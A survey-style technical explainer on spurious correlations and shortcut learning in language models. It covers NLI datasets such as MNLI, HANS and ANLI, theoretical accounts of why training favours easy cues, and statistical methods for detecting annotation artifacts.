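# Spurious correlations and shortcut learning in fine-tuned and large language models

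## What shortcuts are, and how fine-tuned and large language models differ

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model bases its answers on a surface feature of the input that happened to accompany the right answers in training. Such a model does well on test items that resemble its training data and badly on items where the feature no longer accompanies the right answer. The problem occurs in image recognition and medical diagnosis as well as in language processing. For language models, the feature is often a single word, such as "not", or the number of words that two sentences share.

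"The judges supported the manager and the lawyers" does not imply "The lawyers supported the manager", because the judges gave the support and the lawyers received it. A model that only matches words gets this pair wrong, because it answers "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first) whenever every word of the second also occurs in the first. *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair to illustrate the error. The pair's pattern comes from HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) to catch models that match words.

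Word matching usually gives the right answer on ordinary data. McCoy and colleagues searched the training set of MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, for cases where the second sentence uses only words from the first. The answer "entailment" was right in 2,158 of these cases and wrong in 261, so it was correct 89% of the time. The link between shared words and "entailment" is a spurious correlation, because it holds in the training data even though the shared words do not make the label correct. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a spurious correlation and fails when that correlation no longer holds.

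### Natural language inference and its datasets

The task in the example is natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Entailment is looser here than in logic. A premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would conclude that the hypothesis is very probably true. Much of the research on shortcuts uses this task, and three datasets recur in that research.

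Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, presented MNLI, a set of 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. They showed crowdworkers a sentence from an existing text and asked for three new ones: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. This method yields equal numbers of each label, but the data also reflect the writers' habits. An easy way to write a false sentence is to negate the given one. Of six randomly chosen items printed in the paper, both contradictions contain a negation, as does one of the three neutral items. A survey by Du, He and colleagues (2022), *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, reports that entailed hypotheses tend to be shorter than neutral ones, which suggests that workers wrote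 them by deleting words from the premise. That would produce the word overlap that the matching rule relies on.

HANS is a challenge set, meaning that it includes items built so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs from templates, 10,000 for each of three rules. The first rule is that a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. The second is that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The third is that a premise entails any complete clause or phrase within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". Each rule is right for half of its pairs and wrong for the rest. Every pair is labeled either entailment or non-entailment. Models that had done well on MNLI failed on most of the pairs where the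 rules are wrong.

A model that matches words and a model that always answers "entailment" get the same scores on HANS, because all its pairs have high lexical overlap (the share of words that two sentences have in common). Researchers call a preference for one answer, whatever the input, an answer bias. A high score on MNLI rules out constant answering, because no single label is correct for much more than a third of its examples. If a model has no such score, the experimenter has to check for constant answering separately.

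ANLI was an attempt to make a dataset with fewer cues. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave people a passage and a target label and asked them to write a hypothesis that a current model would misclassify. The writers saw the model's probabilities and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other people then checked that the label was right. After each round the researchers trained a stronger model and repeated the process with it. Three rounds gave 162,865 training items and 3,200 test items, and the test set contains only verified items that had fooled the model. Models that see the hypothesis without the passage do poorly on the test set. The procedure works against cues that the models used to collect the data had learned, but other cues may remain.

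### From a correlation in the data to a rule in the model

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, a method for finding shortcuts automatically, give a formal definition. A label y and an attribute a form a spurious correlation if, in the training data,

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y).

In words, knowing that the attribute is present changes the probability of the label. This covers only the statistical half of the idea, because it also applies to the word "dreadful" in a bad film review, which is good evidence of what the reviewer thought. Someone still has to judge that the attribute does not make the label correct. For single words in natural language inference, that judgment is well supported, since no word determines how two sentences relate. For example, Sun and colleagues give the premise "No, indeed, said Cynthia" and the hypothesis "Certainly not, said Cynthia". The hypothesis contains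 a negation, which often marks a contradiction, yet the two sentences agree.

A correlation in the data also doesn't prove that a model uses it. In MNLI, the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high for pairs with the word "never" as for pairs without it. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this figure alone doesn't show whether a model trained on MNLI relies on the word. They compared two models trained on the same MNLI pairs, BERT (which Google researchers released in 2018) and RoBERTa (a later variant). BERT used several cues for "contradiction" that RoBERTa did not use.

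In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy experiment to show why ordinary testing misses shortcuts. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position. It learned to use position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing once stars and moons could appear anywhere.

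Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules fit the training data but fail on new items from the same source. Shortcuts work on those new items too and fail only when the data change in a systematic way, while the intended rule still works after the change. Most benchmarks split one pool of data at random into training and test parts, so the test part contains the same correlations and a model that uses a shortcut scores well. A rule counts as a shortcut only relative to what people meant to test. In the star and moon pictures, for example, people expect shape to be the criterion, but nothing in the pictures specifies that.

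### Learned cue, recalled item or worked-out answer

A model can reach a correct answer in more than one way. In another pair from McCoy and colleagues, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", so the correct label is "entailment". A model that matches words gives this label because "actor", "paid" and "judge" all occur in the premise. A model whose training data included the pair and its label can repeat the label, which is recall. A third model might work out from the grammar that the actor did the paying. All three answers count equally toward a test score, so the score can't be used to tell these methods apart.

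Changed items can show whether a model is using word matching, grammar or recall. If the premise becomes "The actor was paid by the judge", word matching still gives "entailment", which is now wrong, while a model that uses the grammar gets it right. Word matching still works on a new pair with the old pattern, such as "The pilot was thanked by the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the pilot", but a model can't recall an answer to a pair it hasn't seen. A single changed item can still mislead, since the model may have seen that version too, or may guess.

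Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, make a similar division using three items from well-known benchmarks. The first asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The solver has to recall the answer, "appeal to ignorance", because even a careful reader could not derive it from the question. The second asks where Sammy might go to be where the people are, and the association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right option. The third describes a study in which a preschool programme appears to improve children's later schooling, and the solver has to spot that many of the children had already received other teaching. Nwadike and colleagues reserve "reasoning" for cases like the third, where a solver searches through intermediate steps and each step depends on the one before. They call answering by association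 "comprehension", which is a broader term than "shortcut" because many associations are sound.

The boundary between these processes can move with the training data. Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, can turn a reasoning test into a memory test. Nwadike and colleagues add a milder form, in which the model has seen many questions of the same type but not the test questions. Someone who has solved three school mathematics problems may have to think about the fourth, but after solving 10,000 they may only need to recognize a familiar pattern.

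Recall and shortcuts should also have different effects when models keep answering correctly after an experimenter deletes words from the test items, as *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) explains. If the models rely on recall, they should still answer correctly more often on items that occur in the training data than on items that do not. If they rely on shortcuts, the items they still answer correctly should be those they can solve from the hypothesis alone, and the advantage on these items should disappear once the deletions remove the cue words.

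### Two ways to train a model

The models in this research all begin with pre-training, in which they learn to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of unlabelled text, but they differ in what happens afterwards.

Fine-tuned models then learn a single task from labelled examples. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) showed in *BERT* that adding one output layer was enough to adapt their pre-trained network to a wide range of tasks. For MNLI, the layer produces three scores, one per label, and further training adjusts the network until the correct label tends to score highest. BERT reached 86.7% accuracy on MNLI this way. The training is short, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used three passes through the data for their fine-tuned models. The resulting model needs no instructions and can only choose among the three labels.

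Large language models usually go through instruction tuning instead, which is further training on many tasks, each described in words. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 existing datasets into twelve groups by type of task and wrote ten templates for each dataset that put its task into plain language. They then trained a model with 137 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on a mixture of these datasets. To test the model on inference, they left all inference datasets out of the mixture. The versions they tested on other tasks, such as translation, did learn from inference data.

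Many developers then train on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this in three steps. The researchers first trained GPT-3 on answers that people had written. They then had people rank several of the model's outputs, and trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used the second model's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn more reward. The reward can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests, as *Controllable AI* (2026) explains. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of six open models, describes several "mid-training" stages between pre-training and the final tuning. Each stage uses its own data, which could introduce another spurious correlation.

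The user of such a model sets the task in a prompt. The prompt may include a few solved examples, and doing a task from them without any change to the model's weights is called in-context learning. In the notation of Sun and colleagues, the model predicts a label y for an input x from

P(y | I₁ ⊕ I₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Iₖ ⊕ x),

where each I is a solved example and ⊕ joins pieces of text. With k = 0 the model has only the instruction and the input. The answer is a word from the model's whole vocabulary, and this is one source of answer bias. Wei and colleagues note that "yes" may get too little probability simply because there are many other ways of saying it, so they listed the permitted answers at the end of the prompt.

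The labels "fine-tuned" and "large" overlap. Instruction tuning and learning from human preferences are both kinds of fine-tuning, and anyone with access to a large model's weights can fine-tune it on MNLI alone. Usage has also shifted. The survey by Du and colleagues counts BERT and RoBERTa among "large language models", although it deals mainly with models of under a billion parameters, so many of its findings about "LLMs" concern models fine-tuned for one task. Below, "fine-tuned model" means one trained further on a single task, and "prompted large language model" means one that receives its task in words, with no weight update for that task.

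A model fine-tuned on MNLI is trained on one task, so it can rely on a two-way correlation between a feature and a label, such as negation and "contradiction". A model tuned on dozens of tasks is also trained on film reviews, where negation may go with "negative", and on texts to translate, where negation doesn't predict any particular answer. To use negation as a cue, this model must also identify the task. Sun and colleagues propose that large models learn these task–feature–label correlations, and they tested the idea on ChatGPT by removing the task description and the usual label words from the prompt. If they are right, changing the wording of a prompt can turn a shortcut on or off even when the sentences to be judged stay the same. This can't happen in a model fine-tuned only on MNLI, because its task never changes.

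## Theory: why training favours easily learned cues

Standard training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average error, and a low average can hide a group of items on which the model often fails. To measure this, researchers split each input into two parts:

x = (x_c, a).

The causal part x_c makes the label correct, and a is a spurious attribute. In natural language inference, x_c would be what the two sentences mean, and a could record whether the hypothesis contains a negation. Each combination of a label and an attribute value defines a group g. Let p_g be the group's share of the data, and let R_g(θ) be the average loss (a penalty for wrong or unsure answers) of a model with weights θ on that group. The average risk, the worst-group risk and the gap between them are then

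R_avg(θ) = Σ_g p_g R_g(θ)

R_max(θ) = max_g R_g(θ)

Δ(θ) = R_max(θ) − R_avg(θ).

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained models to minimize the worst-group risk instead of the average risk. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, use the gap to measure how much a model relies on a shortcut.

Sagawa and colleagues divided MNLI into six groups, by its three labels and whether an example contained a negation word. Only 1,521 of their 206,175 training examples were entailments with a negation, so a model could get all of these wrong and still have an average accuracy above 99%. With ordinary training, BERT classified 99.9% of the training examples correctly, both on average and in the worst group. On test examples, its accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst group, a gap of 16.8 points. The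 worst group may also contain harder sentences, so the gap doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut.

### How a cue uses up the loss

Suppose that 10,000 training items fall equally into two classes, and that a cue agrees with the label in 9,500 of them. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for each item is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Before training, p is 0.5 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that knows only the cue does best by giving a probability of 0.95 to the label that the cue suggests. Its average loss is then

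−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.199.

The cue alone has removed 71% of the loss. The model's error rate is 5% on average but 100% on the 500 counterexamples.

Learning the cue also weakens the signal for learning anything else. Under cross-entropy, each item pushes on the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. At the start, 1 − p is 0.5 for every item, and all 10,000 items push toward the intended rule, for a total of 5,000. Once the model has learned the cue, 1 − p is 0.05 for each of the 9,500 items that agree with the cue and 0.95 for each of the 500 counterexamples. Each group then contributes 475, so the total push toward the intended rule falls to 950. The agreeing items' push toward the cue exactly balances the counterexamples' push against it.

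This calculation assumes that the model learns the cue first, which doesn't follow from the numbers alone. At the start, the net push toward the cue is 4,500 (4,750 for and 250 against), compared with 5,000 toward the intended rule, so the intended rule would have the advantage if both were equally easy to learn.

The fall in the training signal is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that when two features interact during training, strengthening the stronger one further reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof applies to two-class tasks and to very wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of their weights.

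### Simplicity and availability

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules even when the data also support more complex ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. For example, a single cut based on color separates white swans from most bears but misclassifies polar bears. Using shape instead requires a more complicated boundary but classifies nearly all the animals correctly.

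Shah and colleagues trained networks on artificial data with one simple feature and up to 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature. Scrambling it reduced performance to chance, while scrambling all the complex features made no difference. In another experiment, the simple feature predicted only 95% of the labels and the complex ones still predicted them all. The networks again ignored the complex features and scored about 95% on test data. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%, which shows that they were large enough and had enough data to learn them.

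The accompanying proof covers a network with one hidden layer and a simplified version of the data. The bias is not always this extreme. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that complex features kept some of their influence in experiments where simple features predicted the label only for some subgroups. The paper also cites evidence that retraining a network's last layer can recover intended features that the network had not been using, so a model may have learned a feature that its answers do not reflect.

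Simplicity is only one reason why a feature may be easy to learn. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They generated data from two features, a core one and a shortcut, and made the shortcut more available by amplifying it. The core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, networks relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would, and this excess reliance was greater in deeper networks.

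Hermann and colleagues also analyzed very wide two-layer networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. By their measure, such a network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

α₁μ₁ > α₂μ₂,

where α is a feature's amplification and μ increases with its predictivity. Enough amplification can therefore make up for lower predictivity. Linear networks showed no such bias. The analysis uses an approximation to the network and assumes that items of the same class are very similar.

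None of this work measured the availability of words to a language model. Shared words are probably easier to extract than who did what to whom, but this has to be measured in the model, as in experiments that train models on data with planted correlations.

### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

The neural tangent kernel is a function that describes how a training step on one item changes a model's output on another. For items x and x′ it is

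K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x changes when each weight changes slightly. In extremely wide networks the kernel stays almost constant during training, so theorists can calculate the course of training exactly. The calculation breaks the labels down into patterns, the kernel's eigenfunctions, and the network learns each pattern at its own speed. With squared error as the loss, the part of pattern i still unlearned after time t is

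e^(−ηλᵢt),

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is a number for that pattern, its eigenvalue. Suppose one pattern has an eigenvalue of 10 and another an eigenvalue of 1. By the time the network has learned 99% of the first, it has learned only 37% of the second.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, applied this idea to linear networks. They assumed the training items form clusters and that most items belong to clusters that share the shortcut feature. They proved that patterns aligned with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, provided the cluster centers are at similar distances from the origin. The network therefore learns the shortcut first.

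Their second result concerns the network after training. In a simple case, the cluster centers lie at right angles to one another, each at distance 1 from the origin, and the items vary around them with variance σ². A cluster that holds a share π of the data then has this weight in the final output:

w = π / (σ² + π).

The 95% cue above would give two large clusters with a share of 0.475 each and two small ones with a share of 0.025 each. If σ² is 1, the weights are 0.32 and 0.024, so a large cluster counts about 13 times as much as a small one. If σ² is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.71. The shortcut's lasting advantage therefore depends on how much the items within a cluster vary. Lim and colleagues point out that the effect disappears under the small variances that Hermann and colleagues assumed.

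Right angles describe word matching poorly, because a misleading pair such as the one about the judges and the lawyers has almost the same words as a true entailment and so would lie close to it. Lim and colleagues expect networks to be slow to learn features that separate neighboring clusters, because those features have small eigenvalues.

To test the idea on a larger network, they trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on photographs of birds and celebrities. They measured availability as the alignment between a set of labels and the top eigenfunctions. Shortcut labels scored higher than the correct labels. However, they had found the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, so this result is weaker support than a successful forecast would be. They did not test language models.

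### What happens to the counterexamples

A model that has learned a cue can reduce its loss on the counterexamples by learning the intended rule or by memorizing them. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that a linear model can memorize them. In their data, the intended feature always matched the label. The cue matched the label only 90% of the time but was ten times as large as the intended feature, and 298 other inputs were random noise. After training on 1,000 items, the model classified all of them correctly, with a loss of around 10⁻⁹. When the researchers reversed the cue's link with the label, accuracy fell below 40%. The model had used the cue for most items and the noise to fit the exceptions. Memorization could also explain BERT's near-perfect training accuracy in its worst group, though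 Sagawa and colleagues' figures do not show how BERT fitted those items.

Puli and colleagues trace the problem to margins, which measure how far each item lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. Cross-entropy training on such data approaches the solution with the smallest weights that still give every item a margin of at least 1. A classifier can reach those margins with smaller weights by using a large cue plus noise than by using the intended feature. Puli and colleagues proved that a classifier with equal margins on all items would use only the intended feature, and they designed loss functions that encourage equal margins. Lim and colleagues object that controlling margins does not always remove the shortcut. In Puli and colleagues' data, the intended feature has the same size in every item and so can produce equal margins by itself, whereas features in Lim and colleagues'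 data vary within each cluster.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a two-layer ReLU network learning a nonlinear rule. The label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone, but a third input, the cue, usually matches the label. The cue feature starts with a large advantage, grows exponentially and then suppresses the intended feature. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue matches the label and 0% on examples where it doesn't, even with roughly the amount of data that would be enough to learn the rule without the cue.

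The proof requires the share of counterexamples to shrink toward zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share q, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a calculation for one idealized neuron. In this calculation the neuron first settles on the cue-only answer, with a probability of 1 − q, and the intended feature then grows at the rate

2q(1 − q) ln((1 − q)/q).

The rate is 0.28 with 5% counterexamples and 0.09 with 1%, so the intended rule would emerge about three times more slowly with 1%. In simulations with enough counterexamples, the network eventually classified both groups correctly, but some neurons still responded to the cue. These results fit the survey by Du and colleagues, which reports that reading comprehension models learn shortcuts within the first few training iterations and that longer fine-tuning can improve performance on data without the shortcut.

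### Pre-training, varied data and many tasks

These proofs concern linear models, very wide networks or networks with one hidden layer. None covers a transformer, the kind of network used in BERT and large language models, so applying them to language models is extrapolation.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, derive predictions for an idealized learner that looks for the shortest description of its training labels. A rule costs L bits to describe, plus D bits for each item to correct its predictions. The intended rule becomes the cheaper choice when the number of training items N satisfies

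N > (L_intended − L_cue) / (D_cue − D_intended).

In the example above, the cue leaves 0.199 nats (0.286 bits) of uncertainty per item, and a perfect rule leaves none. If the intended rule took 1,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure), the learner would switch to it at about 3,500 items. If the cue were right 99% of the time, the learner would switch at about 12,400. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of digits, with color as the cue. Across their experiments, including some with a different kind of cue, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually.

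**Pre-training.** If pre-training makes the intended rule easier to learn, L_intended falls and the switch comes sooner. Halving the intended rule's extra bits to 500 would halve the number of items needed, to about 1,750. Marty and colleagues suggest that this is one reason pre-training helps, but they did not test it. Anguita (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derives a related result for a simple type of linear network. With smaller starting weights in its earlier layers, the network can both reuse and refine its pre-trained features, which helps on tasks that need only some of them. Some experimental evidence from language models supports the idea. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's influence depends on how easily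 it can be extracted after pre-training and on the evidence in the fine-tuning data.

Pre-training can also make a cue easier to learn, or introduce a new one. *ModelDiff* (2022) compared bird classifiers with and without pre-training on a large image collection. Adding a yellow patch to a picture made the models without pre-training 9% more confident that it showed a land bird, but made the pre-trained models 2% less confident. Adding human faces had no effect on the models without pre-training but made the pre-trained models 3% more confident. *LEVI* (2024) uses a linear model to show that such a cue can survive fine-tuning because training doesn't change the cue's weight if it never appears in the fine-tuning data.

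More varied data help when they make the cue less reliable, because D_cue then rises and the switch comes sooner. More data of the same kind can eventually do harm. Marty and colleagues added watermarks to their digit images, and these watermarks were very predictive but took many examples to learn. Networks relied on the shape of the digit when trained on a moderate amount of data, but moved to the watermarks when given more. Both effects follow from the theory and appeared in these image experiments. A comparable cue in text might be the habitual phrasing of individual annotators, but this is a guess.

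**Many tasks.** None of these papers derives what happens when one model learns many tasks, but the theory suggests that simplicity bias could make a shortcut harder to learn. If negation favors one answer in half of the tasks and the opposite answer in the rest, the model has to combine negation with the task to use the shortcut. That combination has the same form as the nonlinear rule that LaBonte and Muthukumar's network was slow to learn. But it may still be easy to learn if pre-training makes tasks easy to recognize from their prompts.

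Yang and colleagues found that a cue learned in one task can affect another. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model agent on factual questions, which benefit from web search, and mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. A label resembling a web index entry appeared only on the factual questions. When the researchers added it to school mathematics problems at test time, the rate of web searches rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Code-like labels from the mathematics problems had little effect when added to factual questions. The agent had improved at the factual task but hardly at mathematics, so the researchers suggested that shortcuts form only for tools a model has learned to use well. The web label never appeared on mathematics problems during training, so the agent had no counterexamples to learn from that would show the label mattered only for factual questions.

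## Statistical evidence: finding suspect features in datasets

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how two sentences relate, so a classifier that sees only one of them should do no better than guessing. To check a dataset for cues, researchers train a classifier on only part of each input, usually the hypothesis, and compare its accuracy with that of always giving the most common label. If the classifier does better, that part alone contains information about the labels.

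### Classifiers that see only the hypothesis

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) ran this test on MNLI and on SNLI, an older set of about 550,000 pairs whose premises are photo captions. Their classifier, fastText, treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on genres in its training data and 52.3% on other genres, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

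In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network given only the hypotheses from ten datasets. On six, it did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest gains came on SNLI and MNLI, where people had written the hypotheses. The gains were smaller or absent on most datasets whose hypotheses came from software or existing texts. One exception was a dataset generated from annotations of the roles that people and things play in events, where the network scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) runs the same test with ELECTRA, a pre-trained network.

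A high score does not show which cue the network used, and the cue is not always a quirk of the dataset. In the set about roles, the hypotheses include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which a reader can judge from general knowledge. In another set, software had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences. Poliak and colleagues sampled 50 hypotheses that their network had correctly labeled as entailed and found that 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it had correctly labeled as not entailed. The network may therefore have been detecting bad grammar.

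A low score doesn't show that a dataset is free of spurious correlations either. A classifier that never sees the premise can't detect lexical overlap, because overlap depends on both the premise and the hypothesis.

Gururangan and colleagues also used their fastText classifier to split the test sets into "easy" items, which it had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" items, which it had not. They then tested three leading models that read both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. This gap would be expected if the model relied on cues in the hypothesis, but the hard items may be harder for other reasons too, and a model that ignored the premise would be unlikely to reach 72.7% on them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis later applied a similar split to large language models.

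### How annotators' habits produce the cues

The SNLI guidelines showed writers an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the entailment "There are animals outdoors" and the neutral sentence "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". In the dataset, "outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment, and purpose clauses such as "to catch a stick" are a sign of neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the writers, which is plausible, although they had no comparison group that saw a different example.

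Other cues look like ways to save effort. "Sleeping" is associated with contradiction, probably because a sleeping person can't be doing whatever the photo shows. "Cat" is too, probably because many of the photos show dogs. People often wrote neutral sentences by adding a detail the premise left open, such as a reason or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". The habit of deleting words to write an entailment also appears in SNLI, where 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. None of the most predictive words is very frequent, so the classifier's accuracy must come from many small cues.

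Deleting the easy items doesn't solve the problem. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word in entailed and neutral hypotheses, where it would become a cue for those labels instead.

### Mutual information and the z-statistic

To find individual cues, Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

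PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))].

This equals the logarithm of p(label | word) / p(label). Suppose a word occurs in 400 hypotheses, 200 of which are contradictions, and a third of all hypotheses in the dataset are contradictions. The ratio is 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5, and its natural logarithm is 0.41.

PMI does not depend on how much data the ratio is based on. A word that occurs four times, twice in contradictions, also gets 0.41, and a word that occurs once, in a contradiction, gets 1.10. Gururangan and colleagues therefore smoothed the counts by adding 100, an arbitrary number. If each of a word's three label counts rises by 100, the score of the word that occurs once drops to 0.01, while that of the word with 400 occurrences drops only to 0.25.

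Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced the ranking with a significance test:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information. For the word with 400 occurrences, p̂ is 0.5 and p₀ is one third, so

z = 0.1667 / √(0.2222 / 400) ≈ 7.1.

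With 40 occurrences and the same share, z would be 2.2. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI at a significance level of 0.01. Some words will look significant by chance in that many tests, so the researchers divided 0.01 by 28,000, which puts the threshold at about z = 5. The word with 400 occurrences is well above this threshold, and the word with 40 is below it.

A large z means strong evidence that a correlation exists, but the correlation may be weak. A word with 40,000 occurrences would cross the threshold if just 34.5% of them were in examples labeled contradiction, and a model would gain almost nothing by using it. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest z values for the neutral label, and both are common words with a mild bias.

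Gardner and colleagues tested whether such words affect a model by giving single-word inputs to ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, after it had been fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The high-z words raised the model's probability for their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very unnatural, though, and a model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

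They also calculated why large datasets contain so many cues. In their simplified model there are two equally likely labels. A writer thinks of an unbiased example, but if it combines a certain word with label 0, the writer discards it with probability r and thinks of another. Among the examples that contain the word, the share with label 1 is then

1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6%. Collecting more data from the same writers doesn't change this share, but it makes the imbalance easier to detect. After about 9,000 occurrences, z reaches 5. Hiring more writers helps only if their biases differ, and writers who have all read the same instructions are likely to have some biases in common.

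### Which correlations are spurious?

To decide which of these correlations are spurious, Gardner and colleagues propose a general rule: in a language understanding task, every correlation between a single feature and the label is. They call a task a "competency problem" if, for every feature xᵢ and every label y,

p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels).

Gardner and colleagues give the example of the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually goes with praise, but a competent reader knows it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and so would not judge a review by that word alone. They accept that a system built only to sort reviews should use "amazing". Their rule is for datasets meant to test whether a machine understands language.

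Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this rule combines two different things. He imagines reviews with three parts: a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "The pizza was delicious". Suppose that 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. The word "pizza" then predicts the label, yet changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a review would not change its sentiment. This is a correlation without a causal effect, and it would mislead a model wherever people prefer sushi.

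A word can also affect the label without predicting it by itself. If half of all positive reviews and half of all negative reviews contain a negated verb, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label alone, though changing either one still reverses the sentiment. Such a balance is unlikely in real language. If only 10% of reviews of each kind used negation, 90% of the reviews containing "delicious" would be positive, even if the writers had no bias. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word will correlate with some label, and that picking out the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task. He would look first for features that predict the label but can be changed without changing it.

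Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a related distinction with two probabilities:

PN = P(the label would change if the feature were replaced | the item has the feature and the label)

PS = P(the item would gain the label if the feature were added | the item has neither).

PN is the probability that a feature is necessary for a label, and PS is the probability that it is sufficient. Both are low for the name "Spielberg" in a film review. The word "not" in a contradiction is often necessary, because removing it changes the relation between the sentences, but it is rarely sufficient. Joshi and colleagues call any feature with low sufficiency spurious, including "not", but they argue that a good model has to use "not" in combination with other words. Lexical overlap, like "not", is often necessary but rarely sufficient. Replacing a shared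 word in an entailed hypothesis usually breaks the entailment.

They tested the distinction on RoBERTa with two features, lexical overlap and an irrelevant "!!" that they had attached mainly to neutral hypotheses. After training the model on data in which neither feature predicted the label, they erased each feature from its internal representations. Erasing "!!" made little difference, but erasing overlap sharply reduced accuracy on the worst-affected group, such as pairs with high overlap and no entailment. The model had needed information about overlap even though overlap no longer predicted the label.

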